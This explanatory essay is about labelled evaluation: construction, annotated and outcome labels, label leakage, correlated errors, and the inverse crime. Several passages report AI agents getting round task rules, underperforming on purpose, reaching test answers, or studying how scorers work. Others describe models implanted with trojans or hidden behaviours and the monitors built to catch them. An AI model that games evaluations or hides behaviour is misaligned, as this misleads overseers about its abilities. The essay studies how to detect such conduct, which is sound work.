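# True labels held only by the evaluator, and why it matters who made the test cases

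## What a labelled evaluation consists of

In a labelled evaluation, an evaluator compares answers with a record of the correct ones and hides that record from whoever or whatever gives the answers. Researchers use such tests for spam filters, medical scans, and methods for detecting backdoors, lies or hidden goals in AI models. Errors in the record make the score less reliable. Evaluators can be surest that the record is correct when they make the test material themselves, but the test may then reflect their assumptions. Material from elsewhere avoids this problem but usually comes without a record of the right answers.

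The statistician Ronald Fisher made one small test of this kind famous in 1935. Muriel Bristol, who studied algae, claimed she could tell whether the tea or the milk had gone into a cup first. Her future husband suggested that Fisher give her eight cups, four of each sort, in random order.

Each cup is a case, meaning one item to judge. The order of pouring, which Bristol has to infer, is the hidden state of the case, written y. The cup that reaches her, with its taste and colour, is the observable case, written x. The generator is the process that turns y and some randomness into x, here a person with a teapot and a milk jug. Bristol, the system under study, sees x and answers. The evaluator has a list of the cups that got milk first and checks her answers against it.

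In symbols, x = G(y, u), where G is the generator and u is whatever chance contributes, such as how strong a particular cup came out. The taster's answer depends only on x. Because of u, two cups with the same y differ a little, and two cups with different y can taste exactly alike, in which case even a perfect taster can only guess which is which.

A single case can be an entire neural network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that used such cases, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Some of the networks contained a trojan, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger in the input. Here x is the trained network, and y is 1 if it contains a trojan and 0 if it is clean. The generator is the training procedure, which is random partly because training often starts from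 random weights. A detector receives the network and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the evaluator compares with y. During the programme, the test team produced 19,264 networks, roughly half of them with trojans.

The evaluator's record of the fact y can differ from y, even if the two usually agree. Someone pouring tea may lose count at the sixth cup, which makes the list wrong but doesn't change y. A true label is a correct record of y. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for language models that judge text. They write y* for the correct verdict on an item x. They treat y* as a fact about a claim and its evidence rather than an annotator's opinion, though they acknowledge that in practice they need annotators to establish it.

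Many papers use "ground truth" to mean both the fact and the record. Offenhuber (2025) recounts in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* that the phrase's classic use is in remote sensing, where it refers to observations on the surface of the earth. He finds it used in machine learning for the best available outside check, and elsewhere for whatever the labellers happened to label. Many of the researchers he consulted think nobody should use the term.

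### Three roles that one team often fills

A labelled evaluation requires people to design the generator, score the answers and develop the system under study. In TrojAI, a test and evaluation team, which included the US standards institute NIST, made the networks and scored the answers, while contracted research groups wrote the detectors. The groups submitted their detectors as packaged software, and NIST ran them on its own offline machines against networks it had withheld.

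Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) divide the roles in the same way in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*. They built a program that generates a fictional company, with its staff, customers, support tickets and recorded calls, and computes the answer to each test question from the finished records. They tested nine language models from other developers on 33 questions. Estimated accuracy ranged from 42.4% to 76.8%.

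In some evaluations, one team does everything. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also built an investigator agent, an AI system that questions a model and guesses its hidden behaviour, and scored the agent's guesses. They set aside 12 of the 56 models for developing the agent's tools. Because they released the models, another group can now take over the developer's role by bringing its own investigator.

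The lie-detector study *Did you lie?* (2026) has a similar arrangement. It scored detectors partly on 13 model organisms, AI models it had trained to show a stated property so that the property could be studied. It dropped one further candidate that did not lie consistently enough.

The team behind an evaluation can be one person. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a tool for catching AI rewrites that turn hearsay into flat statements of fact. Kwon wrote the tool, then the first test texts, then their labels, and he calls a tool tested only in this way "a self-portrait". By his account, that first collection made the tool look better than it was four times before he stopped trusting it. He then scored the tool's word lists on 105,596 sentences that other people had annotated for other purposes, so he chose neither the cases nor the labels.

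An evaluator who also designs the test-case generator gets the labels with little extra work, because she decided what went into each case. If the method's developer designs the generator, the cases may contain only what the method already looks for. Keeping the labels secret does not remove that risk, because it does not make their source independent. Some groups therefore run auditing games, in which a separate team investigates a model without knowing what its makers put into it.

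### Where a label comes from

The list at the tea table is a set of construction labels, which record the setting used to make each case. TrojAI's zeros and ones and AuditBench's 14 behaviours are also construction labels. Chen and colleagues define this kind of label formally. Suppose the generator produces item x_i under a condition C_i, such as a particular prompt. The label y_i is "provenance-inherited" if y_i = g(C_i) for some function g, and does not come from a reading of x_i by someone who is blind to C_i. Here y_i is the recorded label, which may not match the fact.

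A simple version of g appears in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a study of how to check descriptions of what a single unit in a neural network responds to. Some of the methods it reviews generate new inputs from a prompt, then label an input 1 if that prompt produced it and 0 if another prompt did. The 0 labels are less reliable than the 1 labels, because a picture made from the prompt "a park" may well contain a dog but would still get a 0 for "dog".

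Construction labels need some evidence that the setting took effect. Sheshadri and colleagues checked this by running each trained model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and comparing it with the untrained original. All the trained models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original.

Often nobody chooses the true label before the case exists. People or models instead assign an annotated label after reading the finished case. For example, a birdwatching club could test an identification app on its members' photographs by having two experienced members write the species on the back of each picture.

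METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did the equivalent with transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. METR already had monitors, language models that read such transcripts and flag bad conduct, but it had no labelled data to test them with. Its staff and contractors therefore read transcripts and confirmed 103 in which an agent had tried, unprompted, to get round the rules of its task. METR also made 1,505 runs in which it instructed a model to misbehave, for example by underperforming on purpose. Those runs also have a construction label, because METR wrote the instruction, and people reviewed them afterwards. A further 8,229 runs count as benign though nobody checked them thoroughly, and METR estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong.

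Unlike someone who writes a generator, an annotator sees only x, as the system under study does, so she cannot recover y if it has left no trace in x. METR notes, for example, that some deliberate underperformance probably cannot be detected from transcripts at all. Careful readers also disagree. When Chen and colleagues had three people independently judge 478 pairs of sentences, without telling them which sentence had been edited, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time on average. An annotated label is in effect another answer to the question the system was given, from a reader the evaluator has reason to trust more.

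Other labels are outcome labels, which come from a later event, measurement or experiment. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the label is whether it rains. If a scan suggests a disease, the label may come from a biopsy. *ForecastBench*, by Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), is an AI benchmark of 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events, none of which has a known answer when the forecasts are submitted. For *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), researchers submitted forecasts to that benchmark on 31 August 2026, when the evaluator did not yet have the labels and so could not have leaked them. The researchers excluded any prediction completed after the deadline, and could score the forecasts on the 229 questions that had resolved by 16 September.

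### One hundred models, fifty with an implanted behaviour

Suppose an evaluator has 100 AI models. Someone has trained 50 of them to show a hidden behaviour and left the other 50 alone. A detector examines all 100 and flags 45, of which 40 have the behaviour and 5 do not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour implanted (y = 1) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No implanted behaviour (y = 0) | 5 | 45 | 50 |
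| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The hit rate is how often the detector flags a model that has the behaviour, here 40 times out of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is how often it flags a model that doesn't have the behaviour, here 5 times out of 50, or 10%. Accuracy is how often its verdict is right, here 85 times out of 100 (40 correct flags plus 45 correct passes), or 85%.

The numbers are invented, but the set-up is close to that of real evaluations. *Cassandra* (2020) describes TrojAI's first collections as holding 100 clean and 100 trojaned traffic-sign classifiers, and then 500 of each.

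Most detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more of the implanted models but also raises more false alarms, so neither rate means much without the other. METR fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% and reports the hit rate at that setting, which is 80% to 90% for its best monitors. The AUC instead summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. TrojAI eventually made the AUC its main measure, after detector teams had put a lot of effort into adjusting their probabilities to suit an earlier measure.

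Accuracy is the figure most likely to mislead. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) tests a detector that searches radio-telescope data for signs of alien technology. The detector caught 663 of 1,200 artificial signals that the author had added to the data (55%) and raised 4 false alarms on 300 images with nothing added (1.3%). The author reports the two rates separately because a detector that rejected everything would have near-perfect accuracy but find nothing. This is true when real signals are very rare, as one would expect in such a search.

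The same thing happens in the 100-model example when the behaviour becomes rarer. If only 100 of 10,000 models have the behaviour and the detector's two rates stay the same, it flags 80 models correctly and 990 wrongly. About 7 in 100 flags are then right, down from 89 in 100. The detector's accuracy is 89.9%, while one that never flagged anything would get 99%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) warns that people validate detectors on pools rich in true positives and then run them on pools where true positives are scarce.

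Even the hit rate and the false-alarm rate depend on both the detector and the set of cases. In *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (2026), a planet detector reached an AUC of 0.97 when the negative cases were catalogued pairs of stars that eclipse each other and so imitate a planet. When the negative cases were real false positives from planet searches, and the positive cases stayed the same, its AUC was 0.50.

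Every figure in the example depends on the true labels. Suppose the evaluator loses her list of labels and has only the detector's output, 45 flags and 55 passes, but remembers that half the models have the behaviour. If h of the 45 flags are right, the hit rate is h/50, the false-alarm rate is (45 − h)/50 and the accuracy is (2h + 5)/100. She can't work out h from the output, and it could be any whole number from 0 to 45, so the accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If she has also forgotten how many models have the behaviour, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

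An evaluator who has only some of the true labels can still compute part of the result. The hit rate requires only models known to have the behaviour, and the false-alarm rate requires only models known to lack it. Confirming that the behaviour is absent also takes work, so METR had contractors check that apparently harmless runs were harmless, and it reports its monitors' results only on the runs that people had reviewed.

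In the example, the evaluator has her list because someone implanted the behaviours and recorded which models had them. Suppose instead that the 100 models came from companies she has never dealt with, which trained them for their own purposes. The detector runs as before and may again flag 45, but she now has every x and no y. She is in the position that Gruenbaum and colleagues describe for a developer without ground truth, who can observe behaviour but cannot measure accuracy. This leaves open whether an evaluator can know the labels without having made the cases.

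## Keeping the label secret and making its source independent are different requirements

Label secrecy means that the system under study can learn the label only from the case itself. In Fisher's tea experiment, Bristol may learn from the taste that the milk went in first, but not from seeing his list. We can check a test for secrecy by imagining that someone changes a cup's entry on the list, and every copy of that entry, then serves her the same cup. If the label is secret, her answer stays the same.

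In AI evaluation, labels often leak through training data. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) gives the example of a developer whose model gets 99% on a public benchmark. Even if she kept the benchmark out of her training data, its questions may come from sources the model was trained on.

Scores can leak labels too. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (Kang, 2026) sets two conditions for benchmarks that accept repeated submissions: a method sees only its total score, and the score depends only on what the method submitted, not on who or what produced it. But if submissions are unlimited, the total is enough to recover the labels. With 100 yes-or-no cases, a system can change one answer at a time, check whether its accuracy rises or falls by a percentage point, and have every label after 101 submissions.

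A generator is independent if its designer did not rely on the assumptions or choices of the system under study. The check is whether the cases and labels would be the same if the developer had built a different system. A label that passes both this check and the one for secrecy can still be wrong.

| | Independent generator | Generator not independent |
|---|---|---|
| Label secret | ForecastBench questions, answered before the events | A Korean dialect test, scored with words that the developer's own rules produce |
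| Label not secret | SWE-bench Verified, built from public code that models trained on | A developer's own test suite, with the answers within the agents' reach |

ForecastBench's questions count as independent because the forecasters' developers do not decide what happens in the world.

A private simulator written by a method's developer is secret but not independent, and testing the method on it can amount to what engineers call an inverse crime. The dialect test has the same weakness. In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) wrote rules that turn standard Korean into regional dialect, trained language models on the output, and measured how much of the improvement from real dialect data this synthetic data could replace. One scoring method counted words from a list of regional expressions. By that count, the best model trained on synthetic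 data recovered 92% of the improvement in how much dialect it used and 119% of the improvement in matching the right region, which would mean synthetic data worked better than real data for matching regions. No test item had leaked, but the rules could produce every word on the list. When Han compared the same model's output with sentences from real speakers, it recovered 72% of the improvement.

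Han then withheld a fifth of the listed words from the rules and scored models only on those words. A model whose training rules included them recovered 91.8% of the improvement in dialect use, and one whose rules lacked them recovered 8.1%. Three measures that did not use the list went up slightly. So the word-list score mostly reflected whether the rules contained the scorer's words. The main comparison used one training run per condition, though a second sample gave 8.4%. No Korean speakers judged the output.

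### SWE-bench Verified, an outside benchmark whose answers leaked

SWE-bench is a coding benchmark from 2023 whose problems come from real issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the issue and the code, and the change it writes must pass tests the model cannot see. The people who wrote the original fixes and tests were maintaining software and had no AI model in mind. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The problems therefore originated outside OpenAI, but OpenAI chose which ones to keep, and its own models are evaluated on them.

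OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for, and another 5.1% had assorted faults. These percentages don't describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. But the 82 faulty problems mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty.

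OpenAI also looked for leaked answers. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some problems. In one example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview did this from the problem's identifier alone. GPT-5 had access to the original fix during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

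Leaked answers are especially useful when the tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included when the project had introduced it. A programmer who didn't know about the parameter could write a good solution and still fail the tests.

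OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro and found fewer leaks, but it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The benchmark tracker behind Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now rates SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". OpenAI has called for more privately written benchmarks, which would restore secrecy, but their independence would depend on who chooses the authors and the tasks.

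A test's labels can also be neither secret nor independently sourced. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports that agents with a true capability of 68% scored 100% on one of his project's own tests because they could reach the answers. Evaluators may have to protect the scoring method as well as the answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated OpenAI's agents for METR and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how an evaluation's scorer worked.

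### Four meanings of "independent"

When people call an evaluation independent, they may mean that the evaluator and the developer belong to different organisations, that they exchange no information, that they model the problem with different assumptions, or that their errors do not coincide. The first is easy to verify, but it does not guarantee any of the others.

METR's investigation is an example of organisations that were separate but shared information. None of the three investigators worked for OpenAI, but they did their work on its premises, over six days in total. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

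Separate companies can also build on the same assumptions and make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on a public leaderboard. Pairs with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for whether one company had made both. On a second leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choice would give 33%, but some agreement above that is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In the most striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated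 link between the two.

Different modelling assumptions do not guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a newer kind of automated judge at scoring text against a rubric, and finds that their errors coincide. A second judge of the newer kind, from a different vendor, showed the same pattern on six of seven panels. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters. If it was rater disagreement, some of the shared errors are errors in the labels.

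Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. For the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51 independent judges, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

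### How shared errors change a score

Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, and 10 of the evaluator's labels are wrong. She doesn't know which 10, so she can only count how often the system's answers match her labels. They match when both are right or both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

| Out of 100 cases | Errors independent | Every label error also a system error |
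|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Only the system wrong | 18 | 10 |
| Only the label wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Measured agreement | 74 | 90 |

With independent errors, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the score is 6 points too low. If the system makes every error that the labels contain, the score is 90%, which is 10 points too high. Each label error the system shares raises the score by as much as an unshared one lowers it, so the score is too high whenever the system shares more than half of the label errors. A system that had memorised all the labels would share every error and score 100%.

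This can reverse a ranking. A better system, with 85% accuracy and errors independent of the labels, would score 78% and rank below the 80% system that shares all the label errors.

An evaluator who knows that 10% of her labels are wrong can correct the 74% score if the label errors are independent of the system's errors: (0.74 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.80. Applying the same correction to the 90% score gives 100%, although the system is wrong a fifth of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) has a fuller correction for automated judges, which also assumes that the judge and the human labeller err independently once the true answer is fixed.

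### Labels from the process that made the training data

When one process supplies both the training labels and the test labels, the two sets are likely to share errors. Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, calls this circular evaluation. He trained models to assign subject labels to records in a US Department of Energy archive, using the archive's own labels. He scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing labels. The models reached about 0.64 on broad subjects when tested against other labels from the archive, but only 0.37 when tested against 1,000 records that he had checked himself.

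On narrow subjects the score fell from 0.54 to 0.03, but Vasquez had also switched to a stricter scoring rule, so the labels explain only part of that drop. He alone checked the 1,000 records. For comparison, he trained and tested models on the curated subject labels of PubMed, a database of medical papers, and they scored 0.95 and 0.83. He considers those scores reliable because the curation is careful. But the training and test labels again came from one process, so part of those scores could still come from repeating the curators' mistakes.

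Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) isolated the effect better in *False Confidence*. They used a public collection of 1,255 neck MRI scans. About 40% had expert outlines of the bones and discs, which a researcher without medical training had drafted and a radiologist had revised. A model trained on the expert outlines had labelled the rest. Juni and colleagues recreated this arrangement with one model as the labeller and another as the system under study. They trained both partly on the same expert outlines and withheld 76 test scans from both. On a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match, the system's predictions scored 0.897 against the expert outlines and 0.973 against the labeller's. Both scores were for the same predictions and no test label had leaked, so the extra 0.076 came entirely from the choice of labels.

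The machine labels also changed the fairness results. None of 63 tests found a significant difference between groups of patients when the researchers used expert labels, but 11 did with machine labels, all of them comparing age groups. The gap between age groups was smaller with machine labels, but scores varied about four times less within each group, so even a tiny gap was statistically significant.

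Using another model's answers as labels can also distort comparisons between systems. When Kim and colleagues tried this, the labelling model made less accurate models look better than they were, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It made more accurate models look worse because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

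Wahi used model-made labels in his own work. In his test of code quality, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. He acknowledges that his paper argues against this practice, but says the alternative was having no benchmark.

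## What happens when a method is tested on data made by its own author

Many scientific methods work backwards from measurements to something hidden. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through a body at many angles, and its software looks for an image that would produce those measurements. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem. The forward problem, predicting the measurements from a known image, is usually easier. An author can therefore test the software by inventing an image (the construction label), simulating its measurements with a forward model, and checking whether the software recovers the image.

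The software needs a forward model too, to check which images fit the data. An author who uses the same model to generate the test data and to check the images commits an inverse crime. David Colton and Rainer Kress introduced the term in a 1992 textbook on the scattering of waves. They warned that an inverse crime makes the inversion trivial, and said the program that generates the data must have "no connection" to the one that inverts it. In *The inverse crime*, Wirgin (2018) disagrees with much of this advice.

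When a researcher uses the same model to make X-ray data and to interpret them, errors in how the model represents X-rays may cancel out. Lionheart's *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* describes a field where this could easily happen. Electrical impedance tomography estimates the conductivity inside a body from electrodes on its surface. Many researchers used flat, two-dimensional models, partly to save computing time, although current spreads in three dimensions. No flat model can accurately fit measurements from a three-dimensional body, and forcing a fit gives objects the wrong position and shape. A researcher who simulated a flat body and reconstructed its conductivity with the same flat model would see none of these errors.

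### A quadratic model inverted with a linear one

Wirgin reduces the problem to one hidden number, φ, and one measurement, d. Suppose the generator is quadratic, so that d = a0 + a1φ + a2φ². The method assumes a straight line and looks for the value ε at which a0 + a1ε equals d. Setting the two equal gives

ε = φ + (a2/a1)φ²,

so the relative error is |(a2/a1)φ|. If a2/a1 = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, the method returns 0.55, which is 10% too high. The arithmetic is perfect, and the whole error comes from the term the method leaves out. Had the author generated the data with the linear model as well, the method would have returned exactly 0.5.

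Now suppose both sides use the quadratic model. The condition for a match is a1(ε − φ) + a2(ε² − φ²) = 0, which factorises into

(ε − φ)(a1 + a2(ε + φ)) = 0.

One solution is ε = φ, whatever φ is, so the true value is always among the solutions. Wirgin makes an exception for a model whose output doesn't depend on the hidden number, but then every value fits, including the true one.

The other solution is ε = −φ − a1/a2. With the numbers above it is −5.5, and the method can discard it because Wirgin only considers values between 0 and 1. But if a0 = 0, a1 = 1.2 and a2 = −1, then φ = 0.5 and φ = 0.7 both give a measurement of 0.35. No method can determine from this measurement which of the two is right.

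### Wirgin's defence of the same-model test

A test that uses the quadratic model both to generate the data and to recover the value exposes this ambiguity. Given the same measurement of 0.35, the linear method returns 0.29, which is wrong. Because a linear equation has only one solution, the user gets no warning that 0.5 and 0.7 both fit the measurement under the quadratic model.

Wirgin's second example is a method that locates a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. The reflected wave is the same whenever the mirror moves by half a wavelength, so infinitely many positions fit one measurement. A same-model test reveals this ambiguity and suggests a remedy. Wirgin recommends measuring at a second frequency, since only the false positions change with frequency. How well this works depends on the search range. For example, wavelengths of 2 cm and 3 cm give candidates every 1 cm and every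 1.5 cm, so the two sets coincide every 3 cm.

Wirgin also argues that a mismatched generator can penalise a sound method. In general, the more the generator differs from the model used for the inversion, the larger the error, so taking "no connection" literally could produce answers unrelated to the truth. He finds it odd to call an inversion trivial for recovering the right value, since that is its purpose. He sees no danger of committing the crime with real data, because nobody knows the exact model that produced them, and a researcher's model that happened to match nature closely would be good news. He admits that his case rests on a few examples with one unknown and one measurement.

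His defence works well for a test of the mathematics, but less well for a test of how accurate the method will be in use. If nature is quadratic, users of the linear method will get the 10% error, so it is fair for a test to show that error. The test is unfair only if the generator is further from the method's model than nature is, which is hard to establish because we don't know which model fits nature.

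Some recent papers use same-model tests for the narrower purpose. *Rigid Bodies as Accidental Seismoscopes* (2026) estimates how strongly the ground shook in an earthquake from the response of rigid objects. To check the method, the paper prescribes a response, calculates the shaking that the equations require for it, and confirms that the method returns that shaking. The earthquake could not provide this check because there is no independent record of how strongly the ground shook.

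*When is the combined load identifiable from a stress-intensity profile* (2026) runs both kinds of test on a method that infers the loads on a cracked object. When the exact forward model was used both to generate noise-free data and to invert it, the error was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error and agrees with a theorem that the answer is unique. When the inversion used a learned approximation of the forward model instead, the error was about 0.48, which is closer to what a user of the learned model should expect.

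### Finer grids and different solvers

The usual remedy is to simulate the data on a finer grid than the method uses. *A variational framework for Bayesian inversion in moving boundary Darcy flow* (2026) does this for a method that infers how easily fluid passes through a porous material. But it draws the test materials from the same probability distribution that the method assumes before seeing any data, so the finer grid removes only one of the shared assumptions. *A Unified DeepONet Framework for Logarithmically Stable Infinite-Dimensional Inverse Problems* (2026) also simulates its 800 test samples on a finer grid, but uses the same numerical correction in both simulations.

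Another remedy is to generate the data with a different solver. *Neural Field Thermal Tomography* (2026), which examines the inside of objects by how heat spreads through them, uses a separately developed simulation program, though it solves the same heat equation. The researchers also made the contrast between air and solid milder than the realistic ratio of more than 1:1000, because at that ratio the equations become so unstable that an iterative solver stalls. The numerical limits of their approach therefore still partly determined what the separate program simulated.

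*Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (Abo Oraig, 2026) compares a CT method guided by a neural network trained to remove noise mainly with total variation, a standard method that favours images made of flat patches. The first experiments, on small pictures of handwritten digits, mostly simulated the scans with the same model that the methods then used, a practice known as the inverse crime. Later experiments simulated the scans on a grid five times finer. For a scan from 20 angles, the resulting mismatch between the simulated data and the methods' model was on average only about 6% as large as the added noise. Abo Oraig says the finer grid "reduces the inverse crime but does not remove it".

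The better method depended on the kind of picture. At moderate noise, the network trained on digits beat total variation by about 3.4 decibels on digits, or roughly half the squared error, but did 3.1 decibels worse than total variation on pictures of clothing. A network trained on clothing beat total variation by 2.2 decibels on clothing pictures, so the weakness came from the training images rather than from the general approach.

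Training on simulated examples is another way a method can come to share assumptions with its test data. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) applies the term "inverse crime" to training pairs simulated from a known model, because they usually reflect reality poorly. In *AdjointFlow*, Hanold, Boffi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for a method that reconstructs an object from the waves it scatters. They trained it on data from an accurate, 8th-order solver and tested it on data from less accurate ones.

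| Test images | Error with the training solver (8th-order) | Error with a 6th-order solver | Error with a 4th-order solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified head scans | 0.379% | 0.382% | 0.726% |
| Triangles | 1.108% | 1.122% | 1.112% |
| Overlapping squares | 1.143% | 1.150% | 1.242% |

The error hardly changed except in one case, where it nearly doubled, although the simulated measurements differed by up to 10%. A likely reason is that the method starts from a rough image calculated from the measurements, and that image stayed almost the same. Random noise had a larger effect. At the 10% level, it raised the error to 2.844% on the simplified head scans, and from 3.4% to 21.6% on real brain scans, which the solver test did not include. The researchers were also testing their own method, and all three solvers approximate the same equations. The result therefore shows that the method tolerates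 a coarser calculation, but not how well it works when the physics is wrong.

### Testing each method on a rival's design

People who develop a statistical method choose the data, the rival methods and the measure of success used to test it, and any of these choices can favor their own method. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*. They took two methods for the same task, reproduced each one's published results, and then tested each method using the study design from the other's paper. They did this for two tasks, covering four methods in total.

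One task was to sort cancer patients into subtypes using molecular data. The true subtypes are unknown, so the authors scored a method by whether its groups differed in survival or, in one of the designs, in clinical features such as tumour stage. The other task was to find genes that are more active under one condition than another. The authors had simulated most of the data for this task, so they knew the true label of every gene in the simulated data.

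| Method | On its own authors' design | On the rival's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus (cancer) | Clearly best of four methods | Fourth and sixth of eight on two measures, near the bottom on two more |
| NEMO (cancer) | Best or joint best on two of four measures | Still best |
| SFMEB (genes) | Best in 13 of 15 settings | Worse than every rival in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg2 (genes) | Good, but failed in some settings | Worse than every rival in 10 of 15 settings |

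SFMEB's scores also fell in absolute terms. Its median AUC was about 0.65 in each new setting, while its lowest on its own authors' data had been 0.72. But it clearly ranked first in 5 of the 7 settings where it did not come last, and MBCdeg2 came second in 4 of its remaining 5.

Nießl and colleagues also swapped the parts of each design one at a time, and changing the data sets made the most difference. This surprised them in the cancer task, because both teams had used the same public archive. All ten cancer types in NEMO's design were also among the 34 in PINSPlus's. PINSPlus had found significant survival differences in nine of those ten when tested on its own authors' versions of the data. The two teams' versions differed mainly in how the data had been cleaned and filtered, which few readers would consider part of the test.

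The results are compatible with bias, and Nießl and colleagues describe two forms of it. Researchers may choose a design in which their method does well, or they may keep adjusting the method until it suits the data they have. Nießl and colleagues do not assume that any of the four teams chose its design to favor its own method, though they can't rule it out. Some details count against it. A software default made some AUC values in the SFMEB paper wrong, but the error helped only the rival methods, and correcting it increased SFMEB's lead. The MBCdeg paper simulated its data with a package belonging to one of its rivals, which one would expect to help that rival.

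The drop also has more innocent explanations. A method's developers know how to set it up, whereas Nießl and colleagues had to choose settings for unfamiliar data before seeing any results. The new design may also test the method on something it was never meant to do. The SFMEB paper included simulations with only one sample per condition, which MBCdeg's developers had never said it could handle. Or the new design may not test what the method does best. SFMEB avoids a standard data adjustment that can go wrong, but the simulations in the MBCdeg paper did not test for that problem.

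Unlike the others, NEMO, the one method that held up, was added to a comparison of existing methods that its authors had already published, so they had fixed most of the design before they had a result to protect. This fits the idea that a design fixed in advance gives more reliable results, but it is only one case. Nießl and colleagues also tested each method on only one new design. They stopped at four methods because most papers they looked at didn't provide code that could reproduce the results, so the sample over-represents unusually open authors.

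### The case for neutral comparison studies

Boulesteix, who worked on the cross-design experiment, had already argued for a more direct solution in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2018). She and Eugster point out that over twelve years, hundreds of papers each presented a new way to classify patients from gene activity, and almost all claimed to beat the existing methods. They doubt that so many comparisons could all be right.

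Part of their explanation is that authors treat errors unequally. Authors tend to accept a rival method's poor results even when a programming mistake caused them, but if their own method does badly, they look for the mistake until they find it. Publication makes this worse. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams with the same bad idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets lucky, and one adjusts the method until it wins, so readers see only the two successes.

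Boulesteix and Eugster define a neutral comparison study as one whose main purpose is the comparison and which does not introduce a new method. Its authors must be reasonably impartial, which rules out someone who published one of the methods six months earlier. They must also choose the methods, data and measures for stated reasons, ideally by sampling data sets from the whole field of use. Boulesteix and Eugster warn against taking an ordinary paper, ignoring its new method and treating the rest as a neutral comparison, because its authors probably gave the other methods too little attention.

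Abo Oraig's CT study is a comparison of this kind, at least in its purpose. It introduces no new method and retunes every method for each condition. On real scans from 40 test patients, the learned method's image accuracy ranged from 0.93 decibels below total variation to 0.33 above. The learned method preserved small artificial lesions better than total variation in all nine conditions, significantly so in six, but it was never significantly better at this than a much simpler method. Which method did best therefore depended on the measure. Abo Oraig also discloses that the CT analysis was developed after some results were known, so even an impartial author still had some freedom to choose the analysis in light of the results.

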